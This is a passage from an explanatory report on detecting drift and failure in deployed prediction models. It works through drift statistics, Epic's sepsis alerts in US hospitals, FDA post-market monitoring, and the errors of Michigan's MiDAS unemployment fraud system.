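Singh's experiment doesn't clearly show how well the correction works. Singh reports that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number with and without it at every sample size. Uncorrected tests of 14 independent features at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh's supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised one on fewer than one day in 30, so the software may have corrected both sets of tests.

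In large samples, small differences can remain statistically significant even after a Bonferroni correction. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* compared US cancer records from different years and found that most differences were significant after this correction, although all were small by the study's own scale.

For large samples, it is better to decide in advance how much change is tolerable. Potgieter and colleagues propose a test of whether any group's share has moved by more than a chosen amount, such as five percentage points. The organisation can work out the effect of a change that large. For the lender whose steady earners default at 5% and irregular earners at 20%, a five-point move towards irregular earners adds 7.5 defaults per 1,000 borrowers, as long as those rates hold. A manager can judge that figure more easily than a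 p-value, and it would make a good warning sign in an assumption register.

Grouping features also reduces the number of alarms. If the 200 features come from 20 source tables, one test per table at the 1% level gives a false alarm about every five days, and a broken table produces one alert instead of ten. But a change in one feature may go unnoticed among nine stable ones. A team in the focus groups instead waited until several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in the model's predictions. "If you combine a couple of signals, you get a much cleaner signal", one participant said.

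Analysts can rank the remaining alarms by how much the change behind each one affects the model's output. Leest and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing each change in old records whose correct answers are known. If a failed database join has set activity to zero for half the users, analysts do the same to half the old records, run the model on them and measure how much worse it performs. Losing a whole group of columns may make little difference, while a short delay in updating one important feature may make the model perform much worse.

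The test has to reproduce the actual cause of the drift. In a simulation of a music service, treating a real drop in users' activity as a data fault put the estimated F1-score off by 0.41 on average, an even larger error than treating a data fault as a real drop.

A simpler ranking uses only the change in the model's scores, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It should measure that change case by case, because du Pisanie and colleagues show that shifts in two features can offset each other and leave the average predicted default rate almost the same.

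### What input monitoring misses

PSI can be a poor guide to harm, as the three changes from the lender example show. The reference in each case is the original mix of 800 steady and 200 irregular earners.

| Change | PSI | Defaults predicted | Defaults that happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery work booms (input drift) | 0.42 | 125 | 125 |
| A recession doubles defaults (label shift) | 0.004 | 84 | 160 |
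| Mortgage costs jump (concept drift) | 0 | 80 | 160 |

Only the change that left the model's predictions correct passes the threshold for rebuilding it. A real lender's model has more than one feature, and a recession would probably show up in some of them, such as savings, but it might do so late. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a debt-collection model can look stable while higher prices or interest rates are already making it harder for people to pay.

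A field can also change meaning while its distribution stays the same. Suppose "steady income" on the loan form used to mean a permanent job. If permanent jobs become rarer and agency workers start ticking the same box, the share of applicants who tick it may stay at 80% even though the group is now riskier.

A model's inputs can also drift when the risk they are meant to measure has not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes, every customer gains an enquiry and many look riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. Input monitoring would detect this shift but could not distinguish it from a real change in the customers.

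People who no longer enter the data are harder still to notice, because most drift statistics compare shares. Suppose a new online form is so difficult that 300 of the lender's 1,000 monthly applicants give up, in equal proportion from both groups. The remaining 560 steady and 140 irregular earners are the same mix as before, so the PSI is zero. Counting applications would reveal the fall, and comparing forms started with forms finished would help explain it. If a group disappears completely, the formula gives no finite result, because ln(a/e) has no finite value when a is zero. The version Potgieter and colleagues use leaves out empty groups, so it reflects the disappearance only through the other groups' larger shares.

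### What organisations do in practice

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Of these, 77% said they monitored their models in use, 47% mainly with automated methods and 19% by hand, while 9% relied on feedback from users. The true share may be lower, since people who answer a survey about monitoring are probably more likely than others to monitor their models. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited in the paper, found that most models in use had no monitoring.

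About 40% of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took them from three days to more than a week. These problems include slow responses and server failures, so the figure doesn't measure how long teams take to detect drift. Respondents could also estimate times only for problems they eventually found. The team whose filter discarded a quarter of its data, for example, could not have reported that problem before noticing it.

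In six of the seven focus group sessions, participants described tracking statistics on their models' predictions, and in five they described tracking statistics on the inputs. A fault almost anywhere earlier in the system can change the predictions, so tracking them is a convenient way to detect faults but does little to locate them. Many teams also relied on people outside the team to recognise strange results, and one participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool".

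Too many alarms can make people stop responding to them, which engineers call alert fatigue, and the organisation may then miss real changes. Respondents to the survey by Naveed and colleagues complained of false alarms and difficulty setting thresholds. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that repeated alerts that nobody can act on may lead teams to ignore monitoring or switch it off.

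Little evidence shows which methods work best in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and most of the rest tool makers' websites. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine had tested theirs in a live system. Only two of the 94 specifically covered monitoring for concept drift, although many others tracked accuracy, which would reveal such drift once the correct answers arrived. The most often reported problem, with 31 cases, was finding which part of a system had caused a fault.

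### Tracing an alarm to its cause

Some researchers propose giving engineers a map of the system around the model, so that they can follow an alarm back to its source. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, describe a map that shows which quantities affect which others, both inside the organisation and outside it. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and then ranks promotions to offer them. When the rankings shift, engineers ask three questions in turn:

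1. Which team's part of the system did the shift come from? If the customer data are stable but the predictions have changed, the cause is probably with the team that runs the prediction model. If the customer data have changed, engineers start with the team that prepares them.
2. Which component in that part changed? The map includes conditions such as the version of a model, the age of a table and the number of errors in reading raw records.
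3. If nothing inside has changed, could an outside event explain the shift? A service outage, for instance, would reduce customers' activity without any fault in the data.

Engineers check whether a quantity changed by itself or only because something that affects it changed. Suppose younger customers use a service for 10 hours a week and older ones for 4. If the younger share falls from a half to a third, average use falls from 7 hours to 6, even though use within each age group is stable. The change in ages explains the fall. If use had instead fallen in both groups while their shares stayed the same, the engineers would have to look for another cause, such as missing records.

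The proposal includes a research agenda but no test in a working organisation. Its main burden is keeping the map accurate when several teams change their parts of the system independently. Participants in five of the seven focus groups lacked an overview even of their own systems, and one participant described spending "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a fault to a change in settings. The two teams that had diagrams of their data flows got them automatically from software they already used to run their data jobs. One of these teams quickly found the filter that had caused a drop in its sample.

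An easier first step is to show recent changes to code and settings next to each alarm. One participant said their team recorded every version change, but nobody automatically matched those records to shifts in the data. Showing the changes beside alarms would help with faults an organisation causes itself. For outside events, engineers need other records, such as a calendar of holidays and marketing campaigns.

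Some alarms will remain unexplained even with a complete map of the known causes. Leest and colleagues include "cannot determine" among the possible results, because an undiscovered fault and an unrecorded outside event can produce the same shift in the data.

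## Checking predictions against outcomes: sepsis alerts in hospitals

The most direct way to check a deployed model is to compare its predictions with what later happened. Unlike input statistics, this comparison can reveal concept drift. But institutions have to wait for the outcomes, and somebody has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, illustrate both problems. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat them early.

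More than half of US hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

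### Testing the first version

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

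At Michigan's alert threshold of six, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. The other 843 sepsis cases made up about one in eight of the flagged stays. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of these cases, so staff had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one an alert might have helped.

Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from differing definitions of sepsis. A researcher quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, but did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

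The result also depends on which predictions are counted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 Michigan stays from 2018 to 2020. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only those made before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered such a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent skill probably came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Early records also contain less information, which makes prediction harder for any model.

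The 2021 results were published 20 months after the last hospital stay in the study. By then, Michigan had switched the alert off once, for a reason the study did not cover.

### What nurses noticed in spring 2020

In April 2020 nurses at the University of Michigan hospital reported that the model was producing too many alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI paused the alerts between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which the committee's chair co-wrote, attributes the false alerts to a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many patients now had a fever because of a virus.

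*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts the model would have produced at Michigan and three other health systems, limited to one per patient per day.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
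| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The number of alerts hardly changed at first because the hospitals were emptying. The share of patients with an alert rose sooner, and a weekly chart of it would probably have shown the change about a week before Michigan acted. These figures combine 24 hospitals, though, and smaller hospitals varied a lot.

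Neither the nurses' reports nor the counts could show that the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed attention. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. The committee was still right not to wait for an audit, which could have taken months while the alerts took up nurses' time in a crisis. Pausing the alert also risked little, because it had seldom found patients whom doctors were not already treating.

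### Results for the second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, where the first version had been triggering alerts again until the second replaced it. The first version kept running in the background on the same patients. The second performed better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When the researchers set each health system's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the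 patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

The 60% leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, when Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores if no blood count is available. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total (60% of the remaining 70%).

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals that ran the second version without showing staff its scores. They got an AUROC of 0.86 using one score per stay, as most studies do. They used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. When they tested hourly predictions of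 sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions, but with locally tuned versions and a 12-hour horizon.

A hospital that tracks a sepsis model's performance over time has to fix its definition of sepsis and its scoring rule in advance, because a change in either can move the AUROC by more than the drift the hospital is looking for.

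### Discrimination, calibration and independent review

Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how well its probabilities match the frequency of events. If a model gives 500 patients an average risk of 4%, about 20 of them should develop sepsis. If 35 do, the model is badly calibrated for that group, even if it ranks the patients perfectly. Suppose a new infection doubles everyone's risk. The ranking stays the same and the AUROC may hardly move, but a patient with a predicted risk of 20% now has a risk of 40%. A hospital therefore needs to plot both discrimination and calibration every month.

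The second Epic version's score is not a probability, so each hospital must work out what a score means for its own patients. In the four-system study, the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most cases.

Slow drift may be hard for staff to notice, because a doctor could easily put one extra missed case down to chance. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how an intensive care sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 would perform by 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, it would miss one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

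An average can also hide poor performance in one group. Tuttle and colleagues found similar results for men and women and across racial groups, but the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. At the same alert score, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older one. But the younger group had only 54 cases, so the 35% could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction.

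All these measures depend on knowing which patients had sepsis, and a rule applied to hospital records may not establish that. Wong, Currey and colleagues used the standard Sepsis-3 criteria, which count a patient as a case only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both miss a patient with sepsis, the evaluation counts the model's miss as a correct prediction.

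A better check is to draw cases at random and have clinicians judge them without seeing the model's output. Random selection matters because staff mostly bring forward cases where something already looks wrong. The output is hidden because reviewers who know about an alert may look harder for sepsis in that patient. The review is still not fully independent, since the record may show treatment that the alert prompted.

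### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a model used to be right 90% of the time, and a hospital wants to know if its accuracy has fallen to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With p₀ as the old accuracy and p₁ as the new one, the number of cases it needs is about

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The constant 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 to 80% power. The numerator is (0.494 + 0.301)², or about 0.63, and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 250. If accuracy were still 90%, reviewers would find about 225 correct answers, and the number would rarely fall much below 217 by chance. If accuracy had fallen to 85%, they would expect about 212.

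The figure of 250 cases assumes that the hospital knows the old accuracy exactly. If it has to estimate that accuracy from a second sample, it needs about 540 cases from each period. Reviewers' mistakes also raise the number. If they misjudge 5% of cases at random, accuracies of 90% and 85% will look like 86% and 81.5%, and the hospital will need about 400 cases instead of 250.

Checking predictions of rare events requires much larger samples. Hospitals can measure sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model catches, only on patients with sepsis, who made up 3.3% of patients in the Boston study.

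| Fall to detect | Cases that count | Random hospital stays to review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, 90% to 85% | 250 of any kind | 250 |
| Sensitivity, 90% to 85% | 250 with sepsis | 7,600 |
| Sensitivity, 60% to 50% | 150 with sepsis | 4,500 |
| Sensitivity, 60% to 55% | 600 with sepsis | 18,000 |

A hospital that reviews 200 stays a month would take more than three years to review 7,600. It can save time by reviewing a larger share of high-scoring patients and weighting the results to match the full population, as long as the reviewers do not know who scored high. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that never raised an alert would be right for 96.7% of the Boston stays.

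Late outcomes add to the delay. Collecting 250 judged cases at 50 a month takes five months. If the model predicts one-year survival, the first case can't be judged for 12 months, so a fall in performance on the first day would be detected after about 17 months. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival at five days. This works only while the two outcomes stay related, and they would not if a new treatment delayed deaths from the first week to the third.

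Running a new test every month would again produce repeated false alarms. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, instead adds up small excesses until they reach a limit. Suppose a hospital judges 100 cases a month and expects 10 errors. Each month it adds the number of errors above 12.5 to a running total, subtracts any shortfall, and never lets the total go below zero. One bad month is unlikely to trigger an alarm, but if errors rise to 15 a month, the total grows by about 2.5 a month and reaches a limit of 10 after about four months.

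### When a useful alert looks wrong

An outcome check can also mislead because staff act on the alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would develop sepsis, so the model would be right for 40% of the patients it flags and catch 40 of 50 cases, or 80%. If the alerts prompt early treatment that prevents 20 of the 40 cases among flagged patients, only 20% of flagged patients develop sepsis, and the model appears to catch 20 of 30 cases, or 67%. The model looks less accurate because treatment prevented some of the cases it predicted, even though its predictions have not changed.

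*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reproduced the effect in simulation. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts differed from its true value by about 65%, and measured sensitivity by about 40%. The error grew as the alerts prevented more harm. The researchers warn that a hospital could abandon or retrain a good model because of these errors.

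In the example, retraining could harm patients. Patients like the 100 flagged ones develop sepsis 20% of the time in the new records, so the retrained model scores them at 20% instead of 40%. That score doesn't account for the extra treatment that lowered their risk. If staff get an alert only above 30%, these patients no longer trigger alerts or get the extra treatment, and the number who develop sepsis rises from 20 back to 40 in 100.

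With sepsis, the error can also be in the opposite direction, because an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help to classify the patient as a sepsis case under the Sepsis-3 criteria. The alert would then help to create the evidence that it was right. Wong, Currey and colleagues recognised this risk. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the second version, which only replaced an existing alert, so the effect was probably small. But a stable rate could also result from opposite errors cancelling out.

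A hospital may not know whether acting on predictions changes outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing this on a limited number of cases and repeating the test over time, because the answer may change.

### Withheld alerts, staggered introduction and causal adjustment

The cleanest remedy is to hide the alert for a small, randomly chosen share of patients. Their outcomes show how well the model predicts when nobody acts on it, and comparing them with the other patients shows whether the alert helps. But the group has to be large enough to include a useful number of sepsis cases. If the three Boston hospitals hid the alert for 5% of patients, that group would have about 52 sepsis cases in 11 weeks and would take a year to reach 250.

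The ethical case against hiding an alert depends on how much the alert helps. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alert systems. If the alerts caused the whole difference, and 14% of such patients would die without them, hiding the alert would lead to about 27 more deaths per 1,000 patients. That would be very hard to justify as routine monitoring. But the pooled result is an association and covers many alert systems, and the first Epic version rarely identified patients who lacked timely treatment. Hiding an alert is easiest to defend when the hospital has good reason to doubt that it helps and doctors can still order any treatment they think necessary.

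In a staggered introduction, wards or hospitals start using the alert at different times, ideally in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Patients on the waiting wards temporarily go without the alert, which may be unavoidable if the hospital cannot train all its staff at once. The comparison ends when the last ward starts, so it cannot detect drift years later, but a hospital can repeat it when it introduces a new version. The hospital can also run the new version silently beside the old one, though Wong, Currey and colleagues could not silence both versions because the hospitals relied on an alert for patient care.

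Causal adjustment does not withhold anything. In the method of Ansari and colleagues, a hospital estimates how far the alerts changed the overall rate of the predicted event, then corrects the measured results. Suppose early treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points, and the alerts raised the share of patients who get it from 5% to 13%. The alerts then changed the overall sepsis rate by −0.25 × (0.13 − 0.05), or −0.02. The corrected share of correct alerts is

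P(sepsis | alert) − effect of the alerts / P(alert) = 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40

This recovers the true 40% from the example. The method worked well in simulation, but it relies on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If doctors treat the sickest patients first, and the records do not fully capture who those patients are, the treatment will look less effective than it is. No test can rule this out from the records alone. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes. A wrong adjustment could keep a harmful model in use for everyone, an ethical risk that is less visible than that of withholding.

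Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, point out that naive comparisons using only untreated patients can raise false alarms, because the model scored most of those patients as low risk. They designed a CUSUM chart that accounts for this. In their simulations, too much trust in the model could delay detection. If doctors treat nearly every patient with an alert, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain for checking the scores.

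How precisely a hospital needs to measure a model's performance depends on the purpose. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) distinguishes estimating a model's performance from limiting patients' exposure to a faulty one. If the goal is to limit exposure, a quick and somewhat biased check may be enough to justify pausing the model while a slower study runs.

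### Estimating performance without outcomes

Some methods try to avoid the wait for outcomes by estimating accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions for 80 patients and 60% to its predictions for another 20. If its confidence is well calibrated, it should be right for 84 of them (72 + 12). If the mix later changes to 50 and 50, the estimate falls to 75, without any new outcomes. This works for input drift, where only the mix of patients changes, but fails under concept drift, where the relation between symptoms and disease changes, because the model's confidence reflects the old relation. A model that assigned 90% confidence to bacterial sepsis when it saw a certain pattern of fever would still do so during a pandemic, when a virus might be causing the same pattern.

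Other methods assume strict label shift, in which only the frequency of sepsis changes. Suppose an alert goes off for 60% of patients with sepsis and 12% of those without. If 3.3% of patients have sepsis, 13.6% of all patients get an alert. If the share getting an alert rises to 20%, these methods estimate the new sepsis rate as (20% − 12%)/(60% − 12%), or about 17%. But if the extra alerts are false alarms set off by viral fevers, the true rate may still be 3.3%.

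Confidence ratings can still be useful for single cases. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a system that rates confidence in a radiology model's output, so that radiologists know when to look more closely or get a second opinion. False warnings from the system waste time and may reduce trust in the model. Hospitals can use estimates made without outcomes to decide which cases to review first, but they need cases where someone has checked the model's output to tell whether the assumption behind those estimates still holds.

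### The FDA's work on measuring AI devices in use

US regulation has focused on testing medical AI before hospitals buy it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper argues for statistical tests that need few judged cases and have known error rates.

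The FDA (2025) asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect changes in it, with comments due by 1 December 2025. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked about monitoring after sale in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals (ECRI, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of US hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent evaluations. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the project has no results yet. The project itself does not give the FDA new enforcement powers. Hospitals still have to arrange their own checks, and ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker,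 urged them to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026).

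## Learning from appeals, complaints and staff: Michigan's MiDAS

A hospital that audits its alerts has to pay clinicians to establish the right answer in each case. An organisation that makes decisions about people gets some of this information free, because those people often know when a decision is wrong and can appeal or complain. Staff who handle the cases also notice mistakes. But appeals, complaints and staff reports don't cover a random sample of decisions, and people can't object to decisions they don't know about.

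The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency received warnings about its fraud detection software from appeals, complaints and staff, and kept using it for almost two years. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and went into service in October 2013, replacing a system about 30 years old. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law journal article on fraud detection in public benefits.

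### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a debt

Until August 2015, a claimant could go through the whole process without anyone at the agency looking at the case:

1. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with other records, mainly from employers, going back up to six years. A discrepancy opened a case.
2. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply.
3. A logic tree, which is a fixed set of if-then rules, turned the reply into a decision. If there was no reply, the decision was fraud.
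4. MiDAS issued a notice of the finding, which became final unless the claimant protested within 30 days.
5. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. A $6,000 overpayment could become a debt of $30,000.

The questionnaire had two questions. State auditors described them in an April 2016 report, which *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) quotes at length. The first asked whether claimants had intentionally given false information, and a "yes" led to a fraud finding. The second asked why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. Claimants who answered "no" to the first could still get a fraud finding if they ticked one of three particular reasons on the second. The auditors objected that needing the money,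 for example, does not prove intent to deceive.

### Averaging a quarter's wages

Claimants reported their earnings weekly, but employers reported wages quarterly. To compare the two, the agency spread the quarterly figure evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks, or $6,500 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The worker truthfully reports no income for those eight weeks, but the agency's average is $500 a week, so all eight reports look false. If the benefit was $300 a week, the agency could demand $2,400 back and a penalty of $9,600.

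Averaging a quarter's wages works only for people who earn about the same every week. People usually claim unemployment benefits because their earnings have just stopped, so averaging was likely to fail on ordinary claimants. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a similar way. An assumption register for MiDAS would have had to state that wages are spread evenly over the quarter, and few people who worked with the unemployed would have accepted that.

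Northern Express describes a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS issued a fraud finding that took her a year and a half to overturn. MiDAS also lacked some of the information it needed because of a data import fault, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

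MiDAS was largely wrong from launch, so the detection lag began in October 2013.

### Warnings before the shutdown

One of the earliest warnings came from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policies and procedures group. He testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud findings and that his advice "went unheeded". The 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by claimants in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, does not establish when he gave it. He may have given it to Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, to her predecessor, or to both.

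Legal aid offices began hearing from shocked claimants soon after the launch, and one office eventually received hundreds of calls. On 2 October 2014, the state commission that hears unemployment appeals ruled one of the agency's fraud findings insufficient because it stated a conclusion without any facts. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

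On 19 May 2015 two professors, Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, sent the federal Labor Department a memo about the agency. Gray ran a law clinic for unemployed people. The memo described fraud charges against claimants who had tried in good faith to report part-time wages, and questionnaires that did not explain the problem. Some people learned of a charge only when the agency was about to take their wages or tax refunds. In June the agency still insisted the system was working properly, according to FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015). By July claimants had sued in federal court, according to Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed*.

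Moffett-Massey had the agency switch off automatic fraud findings around August 2015, 22 months after launch. She testified that staff had alerted her that the system was finding fraud too often. Gilman instead attributes the decision to federal pressure, the lawsuit, press coverage and public anger. Both accounts could be true, since staff may find it easier to raise a problem that is already in the news. Moffett-Massey was also a defendant when she testified, and had reason to say she had listened to her staff.

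The agency stopped the practice without conceding that it was unlawful. On 4 September a Labor Department official wrote to Moffett-Massey that fraud findings required a full investigation and that an automated system could not make them. A week later she replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. The Labor Department formally found a violation in November.

Moffett-Massey also testified that she had not known of any "issues" with MiDAS, although she had received updates every week or two. "It did what we thought it was to do", she said. She may have been sincere, since MiDAS was carrying out its rules and a progress report on a software project can easily leave out how often judges reject the software's decisions. Even the rise in fraud findings, which Gilman puts at fivefold in one year, could look like success to an agency that had bought the software to find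 more fraud. The penalties and interest in a state fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

### Who found that 93% of the findings were wrong

The best-known figure about MiDAS comes from a review completed in late 2016, which found that 93% of about 22,000 computer-only findings were wrong. Accounts differ on who carried it out. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, attributed the review to Michigan's Auditor General. Gilman quotes that ruling but elsewhere describes the review as the agency's own.

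The agency's statements make it fairly clear that it did the review itself. *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with legislature* (2017), from February, and *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), from May, both describe it as the first part of a review of about 50,000 cases that the agency was still finishing. The Auditor General's reports had come out months earlier, in February and April 2016, and for the April report the auditors had examined 60 fraud findings, not 22,000. The figure is more credible coming from the agency, which had little reason to exaggerate its own errors, although by then it was under strong pressure to reverse doubtful cases.

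The 93% does not apply to everyone MiDAS accused. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the agency's final results, which cover every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency made the finding | Unappealed cases | Share reversed | Number reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
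| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% | about 44,100 |

If the first 22,000 cases are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining computer-only findings.

The second row shows that a human check is not always enough. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases in which staff had taken part and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original decision had relied on averaged wages. About a third of the reviewed decisions had therefore failed because of one bad rule that the investigators had not caught.

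### What a reversal proves

In its February 2016 report, the Auditor General found that judges had affirmed only 8% of the agency's fraud findings on appeal. The other 92% included findings that judges had reversed, dismissed or modified, and others they had sent back to the agency without deciding whether the claimant was honest, so not all of them were shown to be wrong.

Even a reversal may have nothing to do with the facts. In February 2016 a judge reversed the agency's demand that a claimant repay benefits paid in 2010, because the three-year limit for recovering them had passed. The claimant could still have been overpaid. In a related case the same judge held that a fraud notice was invalid because it did not identify the false statement. The appeals commission then overruled him for exceeding his authority, and neither decision showed whether the claimant had lied.

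Judges affirmed 21% of the agency's decisions in cases that did not involve fraud, compared with 8% in fraud cases. Fraud findings did considerably worse, but the agency was losing most of its other appeals too, so not all of the 92% reflects a problem specific to fraud cases. Comparisons like this one need a fixed definition of losing. The agency reported that judges "reversed or modified" 41% of its decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016, but that figure is not comparable with the 79% not affirmed in non-fraud cases because it leaves out cases that judges dismissed or sent back.

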